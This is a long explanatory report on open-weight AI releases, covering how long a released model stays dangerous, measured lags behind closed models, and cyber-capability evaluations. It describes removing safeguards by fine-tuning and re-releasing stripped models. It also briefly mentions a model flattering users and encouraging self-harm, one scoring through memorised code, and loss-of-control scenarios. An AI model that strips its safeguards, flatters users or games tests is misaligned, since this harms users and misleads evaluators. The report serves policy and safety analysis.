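# How long a released AI model stays dangerous, and whether its release is irreversible in effect

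## What does it mean to say that a released model cannot be taken back?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers and a little code to run them. The numbers, called weights, are parameters that the developer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs into useful answers. Training is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

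An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that the developer or its partners control. Outsiders use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. Some forms of access fall between the two, as when the developer of a closed model lets customers retrain it without giving them the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the critical line at the point where the weights become public, because the developer keeps some operational control until then and has none afterward.

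Many people loosely call these models "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), so nobody could rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts hardly matter for recall, because the weights are enough to run the model and change it.

### What the developer gives up

A person with the weights can train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), compress it to run on cheaper machines, merge it with other models, connect it to tools so that it acts as an agent, and pass the result on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these uses and adds that none requires the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. People also want open weights because of this freedom, which lets hospitals keep patient records on their own premises and researchers study a model's internals.

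The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power, which limits who can misuse them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk from these models. They also describe a way around this limit, in which one capable team removes the safeguards and re-releases the model, and ordinary users download the modified version. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights itself, helped produce the framework.

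The developer also loses four powers, the first of which is the ability to monitor use. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's servers, where staff can look for patterns of abuse. With open weights, the developer sees nothing by default, even when the user rents machines from a cloud company. However, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that specialised hosting services know which models they run and could help with monitoring.

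The developer also loses the ability to ban users, since there are no accounts to close. A licence can forbid a use, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models, a use that Meta's licence terms prohibited.

The third power is updating safeguards. These include filters outside the model that screen requests and answers, and training that makes the model itself refuse harmful requests. A user with the weights can trivially switch off the filters, and enough fine-tuning will undo the refusals in any model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). When someone finds a flaw in a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix it for every user at once. An open-weight developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants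 to exploit the flaw can keep using the old one.

Finally, a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model the way it can a closed one. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delist a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can look for a copy that somebody else stored or reposted.

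Releasing a model ends the developer's control over it, but that control was already partial. Users trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, thieves may steal the weights, and customers who fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its guardrails.

Both camps in the debate accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control, but they disagree about how much this matters. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open weights with more than 270 signatories, concedes the point. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, makes the same point in a passage that appears in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*.

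### Irreversible in form, irreversible in effect

Suppose a householder posts a photograph online that shows the front-door key clearly enough for a locksmith to copy it. Nobody can ever collect all the copies of the photograph, but how long they stay dangerous depends on the lock. If the householder changes the lock on Monday, keys made from the photograph will no longer open the door, though the change won't undo any burglary that has already happened. If the lock cannot be changed, the copies stay dangerous for as long as the house stands.

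A release is irreversible in form when nobody can recall the copies, and irreversible in effect when the danger it adds does not fade to a negligible level. Every open-weight release that people have downloaded is irreversible in form. Whether it is also irreversible in effect depends on the world around the model, and can differ from one model to the next.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a similar distinction in an economic model. It values a release policy by adding up the yearly benefits minus the yearly harms, with later years discounted, and then subtracting a single lump sum for irreversibility. Ordinary misuse counts among the yearly harms, which may shrink over time. The lump sum covers only the expected losses that come from the copies' persistence and are not already counted in the yearly harms. Commey assumes that this sum is positive for open releases, but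 users of the economic model have to supply its size. In these terms, irreversibility in form means that the developer has no way to stop the yearly harms, whether or not they eventually end on their own.

### Lag, marginal risk and substitutes

The argument that it does dry up uses a few terms. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model first manages a certain kind of break-in in January and an open-weight model manages it in July, the lag for that skill is six months. The lag may differ for other skills.

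Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues define it against closed models and older technology such as web search. The developer Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* justifies the decision by comparison with open-weight models that were already downloadable, arguing that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond those. The more a developer counts as already available, the less any new release seems to add. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many releases can each add an acceptably small risk and together add a great deal. Researchers also dispute how to measure marginal risk.

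A substitute is another model or tool that gives a user an adequate version of the same capability. For Commey, whether a substitute is adequate depends on the capability, the actor and the time horizon. A model may be a good substitute for finding flaws in software but a poor one for carrying out an intrusion from start to finish. An intelligence service might steal a closed model's weights, or train its own model on the closed model's answers, while a small-time fraudster waits until a model is available to download. A release could then give the fraudster a capability that the service already had.

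### Three claims in one argument

People who argue that a released model's danger fades usually say that nobody will care about the model in a year. This argument contains three separate claims.

One way a released model could stop being dangerous is by becoming obsolete. As better models appear, the old one becomes much less useful to attackers. A strong version of this claim holds that defenders with newer models can beat anything an attacker does with an older one. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner reports hearing this from others, with the example of GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking, and thinks it can work "to some extent in some cases".

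Another claim, which Toner builds on, is that defenders adapt. Toner calls the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In that time, software makers can fix their products, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment. Toner says the buffer may be too short or the fixes too hard. The Microsoft letter goes further, arguing that open weights are part of the defence because defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

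The remaining claim is that if one developer withholds a model, another will publish a substitute. The first model to reach a given level of capability is very expensive, but the cost of reaching that level again falls fast. By Toner's account, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

Each of these can hold while the other two fail. A model that knows the business software of its year loses much of its value to an intruder once companies routinely replace that software, even if nobody has mounted a defence and no comparable model is available. If defenders adapt by repairing every flaw a released model can find, they remove the danger even while it remains the best model that anyone can download. Substitutes can also arrive without making the public any safer, as when a second company publishes an equally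 capable model a month after the first, while both are still at the frontier and before anyone has repaired anything.

Obsolescence and adaptation, where they work, lower the danger itself, whereas substitutes lower only the marginal risk, which is the part of the danger that this release adds. If every burglar in town already owns a tool that opens the lock, the photographed key adds no risk, but the house is still unsafe.

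Obsolescence also doesn't guarantee that a released model becomes less dangerous. If the better models are all closed, behind filters and monitoring, the old open-weight model is out of date for paying customers but still the best tool a criminal can get without supervision. The danger falls only if the criminal's targets change, defenders use the better models, or the better models become downloadable, though that last change may bring a larger danger.

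The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models in Britain, has measured how far open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking ability. However, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that open-weight release of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI's reasons are that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can monitor copies run on private systems. Those reasons establish that release is irreversible in form. "Persistent" is a claim about effect, and it needs the further premise that obsolescence, adaptation and substitutes do not together reduce the added risk to almost nothing. AISI does not dismiss adaptation, and describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. But it also names highly capable hacking models as a case of persistent risk,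 even though adaptation may have its best chance against hacking, because people can repair software.

### Which harms

The debate covers five kinds of harm: hacking, biological weapons, fraud, abusive imagery, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop them. There is no reason to expect the same answer for all five.

A model that finds a software flaw can help attackers exploit it or defenders fix it, and a fix can in principle reach every copy of the program. Defence may be harder in biology. Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, worries that capable models could help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years in the best case. The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, because he expects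 AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that a small attack would come first and frighten governments into acting. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not come first.

Fraud and abusive imagery harm people directly, so the arrival of newer models seems to do little to make an older one less dangerous. A cloned voice that fools a grandmother will still fool her after a better voice model comes out, and a sexual image of a real person does harm once it exists, regardless of what other models are available. It is also hard to say what defence would make the older model useless for these purposes.

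Loss of control fits the argument worst. Toner excludes it because societies have long practice in adapting to the misuse of new tools but none in dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Alexander thinks the lag could help even here, because closed models would have some months to warn people and prepare before an open-weight model became as dangerous. That holds only if the closed models are themselves under control, which Alexander thinks nobody yet knows how to ensure.

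## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Alexander's hope of a warning and Toner's adaptation buffer both depend on open-weight models lagging the frontier by at least some months. In 2026, researchers have placed the best open-weight models from six weeks to ten months behind the best closed ones. Estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of four, mostly because they rely on different tests.

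### How to compute a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between its release and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on a given scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on November 4, 2026. Kimi scored 337 on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) designed for comparing models over time. The first public closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

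The lag also grows each day that no better open-weight model is released. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with the same score as before, but Fable 5.1 was by then 93 days old. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Amazon had published Ergo's weights only two days before, so nearly all of that lag existed at release. Measuring on the day of a big open release makes the lag look smaller than it usually is. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier models are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

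The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API from October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting to that day would give a lag of 52 days instead of 64. For unsupervised misuse, the right date is the later one, when the weights were released, because until then Moonshot had the same control over the model as a closed developer.

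### Months and points

The other common measure is the gap in points, meaning how much higher the best closed model scores than the best open one on the same day. It is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which closed models improve. If closed models gain 2 points a month and open ones trail by five months, the gap is 10 points. If both speed up to 4 points a month and open models stay five months behind, the gap doubles to 20 points. If nobody releases a model for a month, the gap in points stays the same but the lag grows by a month.

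Closed models improved faster as 2026 went on. On the Progress Index they passed 323 on June 9 and 337 on September 1, a gain of 14 points in 84 days. By December 3 the best of them stood at 368, another 31 points in 93 days. These rates are rough because the top score rises only when a better model is released, but a three-month lag amounted to about twice as many points in the autumn as in the summer. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now".

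### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models soon answer nearly every question on any one test correctly, and after that the test can't separate them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each test has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability, and each model has a single capability number. Epoch fits all these numbers together to predict the recorded scores as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Exam researchers use the same idea to compare pupils who sat different papers, and here it lets Epoch compare models that haven't all taken the same tests.

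In October 2025 Epoch compared the best open and closed models' scores since January 2023. Open models matched the best closed score an average of 3.5 months later, which Epoch rounded to "around 3", with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. On average, the best open model scored 7 points below the best closed model, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 the gap closed completely, and Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

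For its next estimate, in May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

That figure depends on how Epoch defines "not significantly better." Scores on the index are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, but its range of 148.4 to 159.3 includes GPT-5.5's 158.2. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch refits the index many times on random resamples of the test results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of the refits. An open model that is probably worse can therefore still count as a match. When Epoch instead required the open model to have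 a higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

Six months is probably closer to what most people mean by catching up, and it also fits the 8-point gap better. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI gains about 14 points a year on the index and that Anthropic, counting only its generally released models, gains about 18. At those rates, 8 points take between five and seven months. For the gap to be four months, closed models would have to gain 24 points a year.

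Epoch calls the four-month gap slightly larger than the one it found in 2025. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the two methods differ and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval. In 2024, Epoch estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months depending on the task (cited by Özcan and colleagues), and the middle of that range is about a year. The lag shrank considerably by 2025 and, on this index, has not shrunk since.

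### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public test, and some end up in the data that developers use to train models. Developers can also train models on tasks that closely resemble those questions. In a private test, the questions or answers are kept secret.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the people who run a private coding test called WeirdML, measures the lag separately on public and private tests. It covers 17 tests, eight of them private. For each test, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, on January 20, 2025. From about 110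 such intervals, they estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found an even wider split in a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On CAISI's own selection, which includes non-public tests, it was level with GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI had fixed its selection in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

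An eight-month lag is a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times as high.

Leaked questions are only part of the explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on CAISI's three mathematics contests and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so these contests could hardly have shown a gap even if no model had seen the questions. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The private tests also tend to be harder, and both secrecy and difficulty make an open model look further behind.

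Artificial Analysis has a second scale, the Intelligence Index, which it revises as tests stop being useful. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on October 23, it scored 55 on the current version, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later Artificial Analysis launched a new version, with 60 percent of the weight on private questions or withheld answers. Opus 5.5 again scored 58, but Kimi scored 46. The new version also dropped three tests and added two on new subjects, so the private questions and answers may not explain all of Kimi's nine-point drop. In early December Kimi was still 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models on this index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

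The LessWrong analysts also list several reasons to think the private figures are too high. People who run private tests often use an outside hosting company's copy of a Chinese model to keep the questions away from the developer, and these copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and has access to most of its problems. Another, ARC-AGI, sends its questions through the closed developers' own servers whenever someone tests their models. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky score.

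Even so, the private tests seem the better guide to misuse. An attacker's target is not in any public question set, so a model trained to do well on public tests gains little from that training when used in an attack. The LessWrong analysts suspect that the gap on real work is larger still, though they call this speculation. Experience at the research firm SemiAnalysis also suggests this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) admit in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the firm's staff kept using Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 outscored it on the firm's selection of tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools around the model but largely to flaws in the tests.

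### One model, several lags

Even when leakage doesn't matter, the measured gap depends on which subjects a benchmark tests. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it in July 2026, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The Intelligence Index then gave 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which were Kimi's strengths. Kimi K3 beat every other model at building attractive web pages, but on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

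Developers know where their models are strong and can choose which test results to publish. Moonshot published 35 results with Kimi K3, but scaling01 points out that none covered serious mathematics, hacking, biology or chemistry. thezvi weighed the published scores against the model's likely performance in practice and estimated that it was at least four months behind the frontier, with six months as a best guess.

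A general lag is an average over skills, each with its own lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months for hacking. Epoch's four-month figure is also an average over time, which includes the weeks just before each open release, when the lag is longest. The best open model in the relevant skill matters more for judging danger than either average, because an attacker needs only one model and can choose which to download.

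### Closed models that the public has not seen

All these counts start when a closed model becomes public, but its developer has it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. According to Anthropic's documentation, its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model for selected partners in April and released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model trained from Mythos, only in June.

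The choice of start date can change a lag by months. Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5, the first public model at its level. Counting from when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, the lag is 280 days. The longer figure assumes that the February version of Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, and scaling01 warns that it may not have been the version Anthropic later described.

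Open-weight developers also keep finished models in-house for a while, so part of the error cancels out when comparing laboratories. It does not cancel out for defenders, whose head start depends on which models they can use. Most companies that want to find their own software flaws before attackers do can use only public models, so Raschka's way of counting is about right for them. The developer and its partners have a longer head start, but this helps everyone else only if they use it to make repairs or issue warnings.

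### Why open models lag

The largest cause of the gap is computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. More computing power allows an AI laboratory to train larger models and run more experiments, and experiments take up most of its computing budget.

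Ho doubts that a poorer laboratory could make up the difference by having better ideas faster than its rivals, who can test more ideas and pay the best researchers more. It can copy ideas quickly instead. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories followed o1 with reasoning models of their own within months. But even a laboratory that understood how a new model was made on the day of its release would need about three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Copying alone therefore leaves a lag of several months.

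Ho thinks followers get the most help from training on the answers of closed models, loosely called distillation. Passing much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability on to a smaller model takes only about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of the same practice. Ho guesses from patchy evidence that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Models trained this way may do better on well-known tests than in general, which would fit the split between public and private test results.

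The last cause is release policy. The open-weight frontier exists only because some companies with nearly the best models choose to publish them, and they may change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first. Alibaba has also leaned towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, published ERNIE 4.5 and gave DeepSeek's success as one reason. In December 2026 EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts future models into three tiers for release, partly by how they compare with the frontier. If the two or three strongest open-weight developers stopped publishing, the lag would lengthen at once, however capable their unpublished models were.

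### Can the lag be projected forward?

The measurements so far give the age of the closed model that today's best open model has matched. People who worry about the newest closed model need a forecast of when an open model will match it.

In July 2026 scaling01 extended trend lines on the ECI to forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview. The line for Chinese models as a group, which includes nearly all the leading open-weight ones, reached Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The steeper line for Moonshot's models alone reached it in late December 2026, a lag of eight and a half months, with November 7 as the early end of the range. Both lags are well above the gap of about five months measured retrospectively for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

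Kimi K3.1 Pro has now passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Because scaling01 rates Fable 5 almost as high as Mythos Preview, an open-weight model may have reached Mythos Preview's level on November 4, slightly before even the early end of the forecast. But the Progress Index is a different scale from the ECI, and Kimi may have done better on it than it would on the ECI.

Longer-term projections contradict each other. When scaling01 extended current trends, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but would never catch up on the ECI. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models take to match an era's first leading closed model halves with each new era. In the second era, it took 8.5 months to get from o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1, and in the third, 4.8 months from Claude Opus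 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

That trend depends on which models they pair. Raschka and the LessWrong analysts both match o1-preview with the original DeepSeek-R1, which came out 4.3 months later, and with that pairing the lag does not decline between the second era and the third. In the third era, GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5, scored higher, and kept its lead for six months.

A trend line also assumes that followers will go on learning from the leader as they do now. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows with a simple model what happens if the leader stops. Let *G* be the follower's gap, *a* the speed of its own research, and *δG* the extra speed it gets from the leader's ideas and outputs, which is greater when there is more left to learn. At the outset the follower moves at speed *a* + *δG*₀, so its lead time as people usually measure it is *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). Once the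 leader halts, the gap shrinks, and the extra speed shrinks with it. Catching up therefore takes longer than the measured lead, by a factor of

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

If the follower learns nothing from the leader, *u* is zero and the factor is 1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. For a six-month lead, that makes the factor 2 and *u* about 3.9, so nearly four fifths of the follower's initial speed would come from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly. If it is roughly right, open-weight models that are six months behind could need more than six months to reach today's frontier if closed developers stopped, or if they hid their best models well enough that nobody could learn from them.

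A shortage of computing power may also lengthen the lag. Ho expected in April that the gap between Chinese and American developers would not narrow much for two or three years, because of American export controls on chips and the difficulty of making enough of them in China. He said the gap could widen if the leading companies use their own best models to speed up research. In late November EconoTimes reported that American limits on computing could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. The open-weight lag will keep growing until a developer releases an open-weight model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

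## Is the lag the same for dangerous capabilities?

In hacking, testers in 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which is close to the general lag. In biology, published comparisons report test scores rather than a lag in months. The gap in scores is small, but a high score is poor evidence that a model would help anyone make a weapon.

### Short tasks and one long attack

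In July 2026 AISI compared open and closed models on hacking. It chose two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. The models tried 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, attacking a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit someone with more. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

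GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. This held at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro again matched the same closed models.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a long attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than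 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was released. AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lagged by more than seven months on this attack.

AISI concludes that the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The newer range overlaps slightly with the earlier one and is based on two models. AISI also thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its prompts or tools for them.

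### Why the long attack gives a longer lag

Errors accumulate over a long attack, so a small difference in reliability per step can become a large difference in how many attacks succeed. Suppose one model completes any given step 99 percent of the time and another 95 percent. On single tasks they look almost equal. But if an attack takes 32 steps and any failed step ends it, the better model finishes 72 percent of its attacks (0.99³²) and the weaker one finishes 19 percent (0.95³²).

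In a real run, failing a step matters less, because the model can retry until its tokens run out. But a step it can't do at all will stop it, however good it is at the others, and GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 looks more like this second case. AISI can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of what it is doing over a long task.

Some of the difference may come from how AISI computes the lag. It matches each open model to the closed model with the most similar result. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out more than two months apart, so an open model that falls slightly short of Opus 4.6 may be matched to Opus 4.5 instead, which lengthens its lag from four months to nearly seven. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results.

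Memorized training data can also raise scores on short tasks. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, look for them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code memorized from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Having memorized the original program can help a model find what was changed, but it would not have that help in a company's private network. Closed models also use memorized code, so memorization shortens the measured lag only if open-weight models rely on it more.

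Each lag matters for a different kind of attacker. A professional intruder who needs help with one piece of an attack gets it after about four months, while an amateur who wants the model to carry out the whole attack has to wait longer.

### Is hacking ahead of general ability or behind it?

The US assessments suggest that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than they are overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model four months behind in hacking, level with Opus 4.6, and six months behind overall, level with GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the same pattern. CAISI put it eight months behind overall, and AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. The reason may be that Chinese developers concentrate on programming, which hacking draws on heavily. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came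 out.

Epoch AI's figures point the other way. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports results from the Cyber ECI, Epoch's index of hacking capabilities. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch's May estimate of the lag in general capabilities was four months, but it was six under a stricter rule for catching up, which is almost the same as the lag in hacking.

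An estimate from Lyptus Research falls in the middle. Its researchers tested models on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. They measured progress by the length of the tasks a model can handle, meaning the time those tasks would take a person. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, so at any given time they can handle tasks about half as long.

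The length of the tasks a model can handle also depends on how many tokens it may use. GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At the usual rate of progress, an improvement that large takes about ten months. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up for the whole lag by letting an open-weight model use more of them.

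Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI's 100-million-token attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens. If it had given each the same amount of money, the open-weight models would have had more tokens and the lag might have been shorter, though extra tokens do not help a model that cannot do one of the steps.

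### After the jump of April 2026

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps.

The jump is clear on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches across all the flaws, from crashing the program to taking over the target by running any code the attacker likes. CAISI measured 57 percent for Mythos Preview, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

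Kimi K3, announced in mid-July, closed only part of this gap. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

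But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten. An unreliable model may be good enough for an attacker who can try again. If every run has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten runs give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. In a real company, however, each failed run might raise an alarm. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts, and a deliberately built path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it access.

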